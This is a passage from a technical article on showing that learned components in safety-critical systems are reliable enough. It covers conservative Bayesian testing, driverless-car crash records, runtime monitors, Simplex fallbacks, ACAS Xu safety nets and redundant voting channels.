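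This assumes that, before testing, the assessor considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). By the same reasoning, the assessor needs about 99 failure-free years to be 99% confident that the next year will also be failure-free.

Most assessors know more about a system than its test results. They may have studied the design, checked parts of the code or seen similar systems in service. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor describes their initial uncertainty about the system's reliability as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it after each test.

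Few assessors have grounds for a complete distribution of the failure probability. They may be able to defend a statement such as "we are 90% sure that the failure probability is below one in a million", but not the distribution's exact shape. If they choose a convenient distribution anyway, they add unjustified assumptions, which can determine the reliability estimate when tests produce few or no failures.

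### How conservative Bayesian inference works

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that an assessor can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for driverless cars. For a warning component with a required failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the steps would be:

1. The assessor states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the component fails less than once in a million demands.
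2. The assessor considers every prior distribution that fits this belief.
3. Bayes' rule updates each of them with the test results.
4. The assessor keeps the lowest resulting probability that the component meets the requirement.

If no test fails, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 10,000. Of all unacceptable components, one just above the limit is the most likely to pass the tests, so it is the hardest to rule out.

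The odds that the component is good enough start at 9 to 1 and must rise to 19 to 1 for a probability of 95%. Each success multiplies the odds by about 1.0001, so this takes roughly 7,500 successes. If the initial confidence is only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and reaching 95% takes about 52,000 successes.

Zhao and colleagues did the calculation for the claim that a driverless car causes no more road deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, whose rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

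| Belief before testing | Failure-free demands for a claim of 1 in 10,000 | Fatality-free miles to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None used (standard test) | 30,000 | 275 million |
| 90% sure of being 100 times better than the claim | 7,500 | 69 million |
| 10% sure of being 100 times better than the claim | 52,000 | 476 million |

A strong prior belief therefore reduces the testing required by three-quarters, but with a weak one the conservative method requires more testing than the standard test. With these beliefs, the method also cannot justify a claim better than the initial figure of one in a million, however many successes are observed.

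### When one failure is final

According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), testers with a uniform prior must see 4,602 successes to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will also succeed.

The conservative version keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. This raises the requirement to 46,861 successes. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how belief spreads within each range, for which the assessor has no evidence. If one demand fails, the total rises to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the conservative one.

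A seemingly small change in the ranges can put the 99% claim permanently out of reach after a single failure. Suppose the boundary between the middle and upper ranges is at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. A cautious assessor must allow that all the belief in the lowest range applied to a component that never fails, which one failure disproves. The assessor must also allow that all the belief in the middle range applies to a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000, where the chance of 46 further successes is 0.999^46, or 95.5%. The conservative answer can therefore never rise above 95.5%, however many successes follow the failure.

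The one-failure asymmetry is most extreme with only two ranges, where a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero. Salako and Muhammad admit that this result may look too conservative, but argue that it shows what the stated beliefs cannot exclude. To avoid it, an assessor needs evidence that the component is very reliable but not perfect.

### The objection that beliefs decide the answer

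A critic can point out that the same record of fatality-free driving meets the requirement for one assessor but falls far short for another. A company that wants approval has good reason to report 90% confidence rather than 10%.

Defenders of conservative inference can reply that a uniform prior also contains beliefs. It gives a 99.99% chance that the component fails more than once in 10,000 demands, which is implausible for a carefully built safety system. Conservative inference at least reduces the beliefs to two or three numbers that a regulator can see and challenge. The standard test needs no prior, but it doesn't give the probability that the component is safe.

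This is a good answer to the charge of hidden assumptions, but it does not supply the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. Such records exist for some conventional software, but there are hardly any for learned components. They therefore expect much of the initial confidence to come from simpler safety subsystems around the learned part, which engineers can check by established methods.

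The most conservative prior depends on the claim being assessed. A prior that is pessimistic about meeting a failure limit may be optimistic about the expected number of failures, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

### What makes the estimate too optimistic

Tests are often less independent than they look. A team might produce 30,000 test images by rendering 300 scenes in 100 slightly different ways. If the component treats all versions of a scene alike, the team has only 300 independent tests, which support a claim of 1 in 100. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier calculations in which even small departures from independence significantly affected the conservative result.

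Changing conditions cause a different error. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, objects to all methods that give a vehicle a single failure probability, including the conservative one. In an invented example, five cars each drive 100 miles without an accident, in five types of conditions. One car drives 45 of its miles in the most dangerous type, where the assessor expected about 10. Popov calculates that this car's estimated accident probability rises from about 0.23% to 0.30% per mile, even though it had no accident. The estimate rises because the 45 miles are good evidence that the car often drives in dangerous conditions and only weak evidence that those conditions are safe.

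Popov would estimate the accident probability separately for each type of condition, using data from the whole fleet, and then weight the results by where each car drives. For the car in the example, this lowers the estimate to about 0.26%. A manufacturer that looked only at the fleet average would not notice that some customers face a much higher risk than others.

Simulators can supply dangerous events that are too rare to record, but these tests only measure how the component handles simulated events. Suppose the simulator leaves out 1% of the events that occur in reality, all of one type, and the component might miss all of them. Then 30,000 simulated successes support a claim that the component misses up to about 1 in 100 real events, and no stronger claim. Zhao and colleagues use failure-free simulation only as one source of the initial belief about reliability before road tests begin.

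After an update, it is unclear how much of the old record still counts, because retraining a network can fix one error and create others on inputs that the old version handled correctly. Littlewood considered it cautious to treat a repaired program as new and count only the successes since the repair. Salako and Muhammad cite a stricter rule from Littlewood and Wright, which assumes that the repair changed nothing and also counts the failure and the earlier successes. With the uniform prior, a program that fails on its 1,000th demand needs 4,602 further successes under the first rule and about 8,200 under the second.

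Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many more fatality-free miles a car needs after a software update if the old version has driven 69 million. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the original belief that the car was 100 times better than human drivers applied to the old version and the assessor has no such evidence for the new one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

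### Estimates for each situation

Newer methods try to prevent averages from hiding conditions in which a component performs badly. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate and a measure of uncertainty for each. If it is uncertain which situation the component is in, each success or failure counts partly towards the estimates for several situations. Developers can collect the data in "shadow mode", where a component runs in real traffic but does not influence the vehicle.

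One test of the method used an object detector and a large collection of road images. Overall, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. It did equally well on clear days, but found 58% of people on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. A small adjustment for the scarce data raised the estimate for fog from 23% to 25%.

With only 22 cases, the fog estimate is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because several people may have appeared in the same foggy image. Changing the prior from pessimistic to optimistic moved the fog estimate from 22% to 28% but barely changed the clear-day estimate. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-day results as fog, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it did.

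The result is still useful. The 17 people missed in fog are about 0.07% of everyone in the images. If real conditions matched those in the images, misses in this rare situation alone would be almost seven times an overall limit of 1 in 10,000.

Splitting the data by situation requires more tests. Supporting a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 in each of ten situations takes 300,000 failure-free tests. An assessor who only needs the overall average can set looser limits for rare situations. If a situation makes up 0.1% of demands, a 5% failure probability there uses half of an overall limit of 1 in 10,000, and 59 failure-free tests can support that 5% limit. Looser limits save a lot of testing but give little protection to people who often face the rare situation, such as someone who drives through fog every morning.

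### What driverless cars have shown by 2026

Driverless cars provide one of the largest public records of learned systems in safety-critical use. The record covers complete vehicles with all their backups, so it gives little information about the failure probability of any one component.

The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. According to Carrier Management (2026), the robotaxis had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate, there would have been about 200.

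The average again combines different results. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars did not use freeways during the study, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury.

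Waymo has since published a much larger record of its own. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. On its safety page, Waymo puts the rate of the serious crashes at 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo would have had about three serious crashes over the 271 million miles, and human drivers about 57.

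Critics question the comparison with human drivers more than the accident count. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking rather than better driving software. This objection matters for explaining the result, but it matters less to a city that wants to know whether injuries on its streets would fall.

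Waymo's record of 271 million miles is still too short to pass the standard test for deaths alone. The test requires 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was fatally hit by a passenger car. Excluding this death because the robotaxi was not at fault would require the same exclusion for human drivers. The human death rate is also a national figure from 2013 for all types of road, while Waymo's record covers only city streets.

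Results for single cities are weaker still. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles, over which a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A car only as safe as a human driver would have about a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

Conditions also changed as the cars accumulated miles. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Millions of safe miles on city streets could not have shown whether the cars were ready for construction sites on freeways.

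### Formal verification and robustness testing

Tests check individual inputs, while formal verification proves a statement about every input in a defined set. For a neural network that recognises signs, engineers might start with one correctly recognised image and define the set as all images whose pixels each differ only slightly from the corresponding pixels in the original. A verification program then calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce from this set. If the lowest possible score for "sign" is above the threshold, the network will not miss the sign in any of these images.

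Such a proof covers more images than anyone could test, and it has no sampling error. But if the calculated ranges are too wide, the program may fail to prove a true statement. More exact methods avoid this but can become extremely slow for large networks.

To get a failure probability from a proof, the assessor must also know what share of real demands falls inside the verified sets. A claim of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence again takes about 30,000 representative demands, all of them inside the sets. This still saves substantial work, because no expert has to judge the right answer for each demand, provided the right answer is the same throughout each set. This method could work for a component that takes a handful of sensor readings, where the sets can cover nearly everything that occurs. It does not work for a camera, because a new photograph almost never matches an old one to within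 a small change in every pixel.

Littlewood names three limits of proofs for any software: the proof may contain an error, the program may be too large to prove correct, and the formal specification may not capture what the engineers wanted. Better tools have eased the first two since 2000. The third is especially serious for learned components, because developers often use learning where nobody can write down the rule. For example, an engineer can formally specify that the output must not change when the image gets 5% darker, but not that it must be correct for every faded No Entry sign.

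In robustness testing, engineers alter inputs and check whether the output changes. They may add blur, noise or artificial fog, or use a program to search for the smallest change that causes an error. These tests find weaknesses with little effort, and any error they find disproves a claim that the component handles all such inputs.

The share of altered images that a component gets wrong is not its probability of failure on demand, because the alterations occur less often in service than in the test. If a search for such errors finds none, some may still exist, whereas a proof would rule them out.

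Robustness testing and formal proofs work best alongside representative tests. Developers can use robustness testing to find conditions that need more data, and proofs can rule out particular errors, such as a warning that disappears when the measured danger increases. It is more realistic to prove the complete behaviour of short written rules with few inputs, which is one reason to use such rules in the fallback.

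## Building a safe fallback around the component

Short written rules are a good fallback only if the system switches to them when the learned component is wrong. The designer needs a way to recognise when the component cannot be trusted, and a safe action for the system to take when that happens. A learned component can be wrong without any sign of failure, so any fail-safe behaviour has to come from the system around it.

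### What makes a railway signal fail-safe

Railway engineers developed a classic fail-safe design, the track circuit, in the 1870s. It sends a small current along one rail, through a relay and back along the other. While the current flows, the relay lets the signal show green. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current bypasses the relay and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a flat battery also cuts off the current, so the circuit shows "occupied" and trains stop.

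This works because there is a safe state (stopped trains) and because the failure can be detected, since it has the same effect as a train. It protects only against failures the engineers foresaw. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate the wheels, and the circuit then shows "clear" with a train on it.

A neural network that gives wrong answers usually keeps running normally. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested it on images from another. It found 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the first hospital but only 0.8%, or 1 case in 121, at the second. The network still tended to give patients with fluid higher scores than patients without it. But nearly all the scores for patients with fluid were now below the alarm threshold, so the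 missed cases looked like healthy patients.

### When silence is safe, when an alarm is safe, and when neither is

What the system should do in case of doubt depends on which output is harmless.

| Safe output | Example | Action when the component fails or is not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A camera that stops an industrial robot when a person comes near | Default to alarm: stop the robot |
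| Silence | The cockpit alert for No Entry signs | Default to silence, and show that the alert is off |
| Neither | A system that tells an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another | Keep operating on a backup |

Stopping the robot loses some production and hurts nobody. But if it stops needlessly every few minutes, workers have a reason to disable the camera, as staff at Guam did with the altitude warning.

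The taxiing alert can safely stay silent as long as the pilots look for the signs themselves. They also need to know when the alert is off, or they may take its silence to mean that the way is clear.

A collision avoidance system can fail to prevent a crash if it gives no instruction, or cause one if it gives a wrong instruction. It therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. This is more demanding than fail-safe design because the backup has to give good advice, not just shut something down. Missile early warning systems also have to be fail-operational.

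The right action can also change from moment to moment. A driverless car can usually stop at the roadside, but stopping in the fast lane of a freeway is dangerous, so a car there must be able to keep driving until it reaches a safe place.

### Detecting a lost signal

The easiest failures to detect are those in which the component stops working. A typical check has four steps:

1. The component sends a message at fixed intervals, even when it detects no danger. Each message contains a counter and the time of the measurement.
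2. A separate timer checks that a message has arrived, that the counter has advanced and that the measurement is recent. This also reveals a frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture.
3. From time to time, the system gives the component a stored test input with a known answer.
4. If any check fails, the system takes its default action.

These checks can miss a failure if the software reports it as an ordinary number. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes eleven silent defects in a system that combines several detectors of AI-generated images. In nine of them, a failure appeared as a value within the normal output range. In one defect, the system used a score of 0.0 to mean that a detector had failed. If a warning system also used 0.0 to mean "no danger", a crash would be indistinguishable from a safe reading.

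Giving failure its own data type prevents the rest of the program from treating it as a measurement. The designer must still decide what the rest of the system does when a score is missing. For example, averaging the remaining scores may leave out the only detector that could have detected the danger.

### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares the component's inputs and outputs with information from other sources. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds runways in camera images. They assumed that satellite positioning and motion sensors supply the aircraft's position and angle. The monitor rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or is banking by more than 10 degrees, because the network is not intended for those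 conditions.

Other rules check the output. For example, a detected runway should have a possible shape, and it should not vanish in one image and return in the next. Engineers can verify these rules by ordinary methods, but the rules can't catch a plausible error, such as mistaking a road of the right size in roughly the right place for the runway.

### A simple controller that takes over

In the Simplex architecture, a simple controller that engineers can verify stands by while a more capable one does the work. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers safely, and it is now a common form of runtime assurance, the general name for enforcing safety while a system operates. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. They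 work together as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident after that action.
3. If it could, the system carries out the proposal. If not, the safe controller takes over.
4. The learned controller gets control back only when there is a comfortable margin, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth.

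Suppose a learned controller steers a taxiing aircraft at 30 knots towards a line it must not cross. The brakes need 20 metres to stop it, and the monitor checks twice a second. The aircraft covers almost 8 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup once the line is within 28 metres. With a threshold of 20 metres, the aircraft might be 21 metres from the line at one check and 13 at the next, too late to stop. If the backup is a pilot who takes three seconds to react, the threshold rises to about 74 metres.

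The hard part is working out which situations the backup can still recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The backup takes over too late if the estimate is too generous, and unnecessarily if it is too cautious.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose of a fallback is to limit what the learned controller may do, not to prove it correct. A designer can limit a warning component in the same way. In a fire alarm, a written rule could sound the bell above 70°C, while a learned smoke detector may sound it earlier but can never cancel it. The system then catches every fire that the rule alone would catch, however badly the detector performs. The detector can still add false alarms,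 so this arrangement suits applications where an alarm is safe. Where silence is safe, the designer can instead allow an alarm only when the rule's condition is also met.

Simplex works best when the monitor can measure the danger directly, for example as the distance to a line on an airport map, but many warning components exist because nobody can do that. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex to perception by pairing a learned detector with a simpler, verifiable one. This helps only with dangers that the simpler detector can also find.

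### Abstention and handover

A component can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low. This requires a confidence score, often the probability that the network assigns to its top answer.

1. Developers run the component on labelled cases that they did not use for training.
2. They choose a confidence threshold that keeps errors among the accepted answers below a limit. Conformal methods can provide such limits.
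3. In use, the system accepts answers above the threshold and sends the rest to a person or a slower model.
4. If no answer comes back before the deadline, the system takes its default action.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) tests a rule of this kind with error limits of 5% and 10%, set using 250 to 1,000 labelled images. All the test images resembled the training data, so the results don't show that the limits would hold in new conditions.

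In Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray study, the network reported 1,160 findings on images from two Hanoi hospitals that were unfamiliar to it, and 57% of those findings were false. Having the network abstain on the less confident half reduced the false share to 42% among the findings it kept. If a doctor reviewed the other 580 findings, about 170 of them would be real. The accepted half would still contain about 240 false findings that nobody had checked.

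Confidence is even less useful when the component misses something. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that an object detector can overlook a person and return an empty result without any warning. Without a detection there is no confidence score to check, so the monitor has to judge the whole image. Handing the task to a person also assumes that they have time to respond and can still do it without help, and testers have to measure both.

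### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Dario and colleagues built a simple version:

1. For every training image, calculate the brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges.
2. Record the normal range of each property, leaving out the most extreme values.
3. In use, calculate the same four properties for each new image.
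4. Reject the image if any of them is outside its normal range.

More complex detectors examine the values inside the network and measure how far they are from the values that training images produced.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach has a flaw that better scoring or larger models won't fix. A network learns only the features it needs to separate its own categories. They trained a network on cats, aeroplanes and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so the two produced similar internal values. A standard detector separated the dogs from the familiar images with an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

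The component may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject an image of a runway in unusually bright light even if the network recognised the runway, and would accept an ordinary image in which the network missed it.

### What a monitor and its fallback have to achieve

Suppose a component makes 10,000 judgements a day with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors. Of the ten daily errors, the monitor sends nine to the fallback and misses one. The rate of uncaught errors falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

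If the monitor also rejects 2% of the ordinary cases, which the component would have handled correctly, the system uses the fallback another 200 times a day, or about 22 needless uses for each useful one. If the fallback is a person who needs two minutes per case, the work takes seven hours a day. If the fallback is a default alarm, it goes off falsely about 200 times a day, and people may start to ignore it.

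The fallback makes errors too. With e for the component's error rate, c for the share of errors the monitor catches, r for the share of correct answers it rejects and f for the fallback's error rate, the total is:

total error rate = e × (1 − c) + [e × c + (1 − e) × r] × f

If the fallback is wrong in 1% of the cases it receives, it adds about two errors a day to the roughly one that gets past the monitor, for a total of about three instead of ten. If the fallback is wrong more than 4.3% of the time, the system makes more errors with the monitor than without it. Testers should measure the fallback's error rate on the cases the monitor rejects, because these are likely to be harder than average for the fallback too.

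### How well monitors perform

Few published monitors come close to catching 90% of errors while rejecting only 2% of correct answers. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 simulated landing images: the check of flying conditions, the detector of unfamiliar images, and one that looks for unusual values inside the network. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images.

| Monitor | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
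|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flying conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting 41% at random would have been only slightly worse, leaving accepted errors at 12.0% of all images instead of 10.5%. As the last column shows, the network was still wrong on almost 18% of the accepted images. The network was small, the standard for a correct detection was strict and the monitors were deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

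The detector of unfamiliar images behaved very differently when the researchers degraded the pictures. With slight random noise, it rejected 99.8% of them. That removed every error but left the aircraft relying almost entirely on its fallback, even though the network was right on 68% of the images. With moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the detector caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

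A monitor trained on a component's actual mistakes can do much better than one that only detects unfamiliar inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues studied a detector that found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects images in which the detector has probably missed someone. At a setting that rejected 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to about 65%.

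The gain was much smaller in unfamiliar conditions. Across cartoons, sketches, bad weather and three other styles, the share of people found rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather alone, the most relevant condition for a vehicle, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor is built so that random input almost always produces a warning. This design choice is worth copying because it means the monitor tends to fail safely when it receives nonsense.

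*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 ways of detecting an image classifier's errors under changed conditions. On three networks reported in detail, the best method had an average area under the curve of 0.84 to 0.86. The network's own confidence was nearly as good, at 0.83 to 0.85. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an area of 0.85 that rejects 2% of correct answers catches only about 28% of errors. To catch 90%, it would have to reject about 43% of correct answers. Under the same assumption, a monitor needs an area of about 0.99 to catch 90% of errors while rejecting only 2% of correct answers.

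### Why confident errors make 90% optimistic

A monitor's measured catch rate is an average over the errors in the test. Most monitors react to uncertainty or unusual values, so they catch low-confidence errors far more often than high-confidence ones. Shin and Kim's method, for example, cannot detect an error when the input looks typical of the wrong category.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hesitant errors and 10% of confident ones (invented figures). If 6% of the errors in the test are confident, the measured catch rate is 90%. If 40% of errors in service are confident, the catch rate falls to 61%, and the rate of uncaught errors rises from 10^-4 to 3.9 × 10^-4. The component's overall error rate may also rise, because conditions that produce new confident errors usually produce more errors of all kinds.

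The component's errors will probably be confident more often in service than in tests. Developers often create test errors by blurring or darkening images, which also tends to make a network less certain. They then fix the errors that their tests and monitors reveal, so the remaining ones are disproportionately those that no monitor detected. An attacker would also look for inputs on which the component is both wrong and confident.

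Even the monitor's average catch rate is hard to measure. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 100,000 labelled cases to find 100 errors. If the monitor catches 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 82% to 95%, and the sample may contain only a few confident errors.

Some developers hope that heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the component will help people spot confident errors. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain the information needed to do this. They measured how strongly each map focused on the chest and added this measure to a monitor that already used the network's confidence. The monitor's area under the curve never rose by more than 0.011. For one network, predictions with chest-focused maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital but more likely to be right in Hanoi, so a rule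 learned at the first site made the monitor worse at the second.

### Collision avoidance with networks and tables

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft shows how a fallback can protect against confident errors. Once a second, it chooses one of five instructions: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up the instruction in large tables using the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they reach the same height, and the previous instruction. Engineers calculated the tables in advance from a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters.

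The tables take up several gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a replacement made of 45 small neural networks that needs only about 3 megabytes, but nobody had proved that it made collisions impossible. Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (2017) notes that such testing cannot rule out faults between the tested situations.

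The networks' average accuracy is misleading because they are much less accurate when a turn is required. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of them with the original tables in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations that required no action, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn.

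Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but added the original table as a fallback wherever they could not verify the network. Before flight, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers divide all possible situations into small boxes that follow the grid of the table.
2. For each box, a verification program works out every instruction that the network could give anywhere inside it.
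3. If the table gives all of those instructions at the corners of the box, the network passes for that box.
4. If it does not, or if the program cannot decide, the engineers store the box and its table entries in a "safety net".

During flight, a simple check tests whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise it uses the network. The check does not depend on the network's confidence. Engineers have already identified where the network may be wrong, so a high-confidence error there is no more dangerous than a low-confidence one.

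This first version covered only part of the problem, because the team fixed the speeds of both aircraft and assumed they were already at the same height. These restrictions left 304,000 boxes.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to two simplified public systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They tested the networks at every point of the table's grid and stored every error. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points for turns, which left roughly 7,500 errors to store, and at 97.77% for climbs and descents, which left roughly 810,000. The complete systems took up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes, compared with at least 4,096 for the full tables.

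That comparison makes the saving look larger than it is, because the simplified systems cover far fewer situations than the full one. Storing one byte of advice per grid point would take only about 2 mebibytes for the smaller system and 35 mebibytes for the larger, less than the networks and safety nets together. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the larger system to about 20 mebibytes. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified product.

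Their guarantee also holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, so its safety between points depends on how fine the grid is. Damour and colleagues' boxes also cover the space between points, but take much more work to verify.

The network may be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944-megabyte table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes by merging repeated patterns of decisions. The compressed tables reproduce every instruction but leave out the scores behind the instructions, so they cannot yet handle several approaching aircraft at once.

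### Does a fallback make the component's reliability unimportant?

Christensen and colleagues give the best case for building a safe fallback around the component. In their design, even the worst network is acceptable for certification because a stored table corrects each of its errors. A better network saves memory but doesn't make the system safer. Simplex has the same advantage because engineers only have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, which is far easier than verifying a large network.

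The safety argument depends on a monitor that catches every dangerous error and a fallback that is safe whenever it takes over. ACAS Xu comes close to meeting both conditions because its lookup table already contains the right answer for every point on its grid. Smoke detectors and sepsis models have no such table, and if they did, the learned component would be useful only for saving memory.

Even in ACAS Xu, being correct only means that the system agrees with the original tables. Boniol and colleagues checked those tables against ten safety properties that earlier researchers had proposed, and four of the properties failed in at least one table. Either those properties were poorly chosen or the tables contain mistakes, which the safety net would reproduce exactly.

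Even with a monitor that catches 90% of errors, halving the component's error rate still halves the number that get through. A less reliable component also sends more cases to the fallback, which uses up staff time or causes more default alarms. A designer who needs an uncaught error rate of 10^-4 can accept a component error rate of 10^-3 if the monitor catches 90% of errors, but only about 2.6 × 10^-4 if it catches 61%. If nobody has tested the monitor on confident errors from the intended operating conditions, the designer should assume it catches nothing and require 10^-4 from the component alone.

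## Adding redundant channels and checking that they fail separately

A designer who needs an error rate of 1 in 10,000 but cannot get it from one component can try using two. In a redundant system, each complete path from sensor to warning is a channel. If two channels each miss 1 danger in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 danger in 10,000. But misses are rarely unrelated, so the designer has to find out how often both channels miss the same danger.

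### Voting rules for independent channels

Suppose each of two channels misses 1% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, independently of the other. If either channel can sound the alarm, the system misses a danger only when both channels miss it, so its miss rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. It gives a false alarm when at least one channel does, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both channels must agree before the alarm sounds, the miss rate is 1.99% and the false-alarm rate is 0.01%.

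With three channels and a majority vote, the system is wrong when at least two channels are. If each is wrong with probability p:

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

| The system sounds if | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true, if 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| its only channel does | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| either of two does | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
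| both of two do | 1.99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| at least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% | 25% |

Two-out-of-three voting makes both errors about 34 times rarer, which no change of threshold can do, but only because the channels are independent.

The "either of two" rule suits systems where an alarm is the safe output, such as the camera that stops a robot, and "both of two" suits those where silence is safe, such as the alert for No Entry signs. When both errors do serious harm, as in aircraft collision avoidance, "two out of three" is usually the best choice. At the base rate in the table, it has a lower expected loss than either two-channel rule whenever a miss is between about 100 and 990,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

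The rules also differ in how they handle a broken channel. If one of three channels goes dead and the system counts it as silent, the other two must both sound to trigger an alarm, and misses rise from 0.03% to 2%. If the system counts the dead channel as an alarm, false alarms rise to 2% instead. The designer has to choose in advance how the system will count a dead channel.

### Why separately built channels fail on the same cases

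In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They imagine all the programmers who might have written a program to a given specification, and define θ(x) as the share of their programs that would fail on input x. θ is near 0 for an easy input and 0.5 for an input that half the programs would get wrong.

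If a designer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

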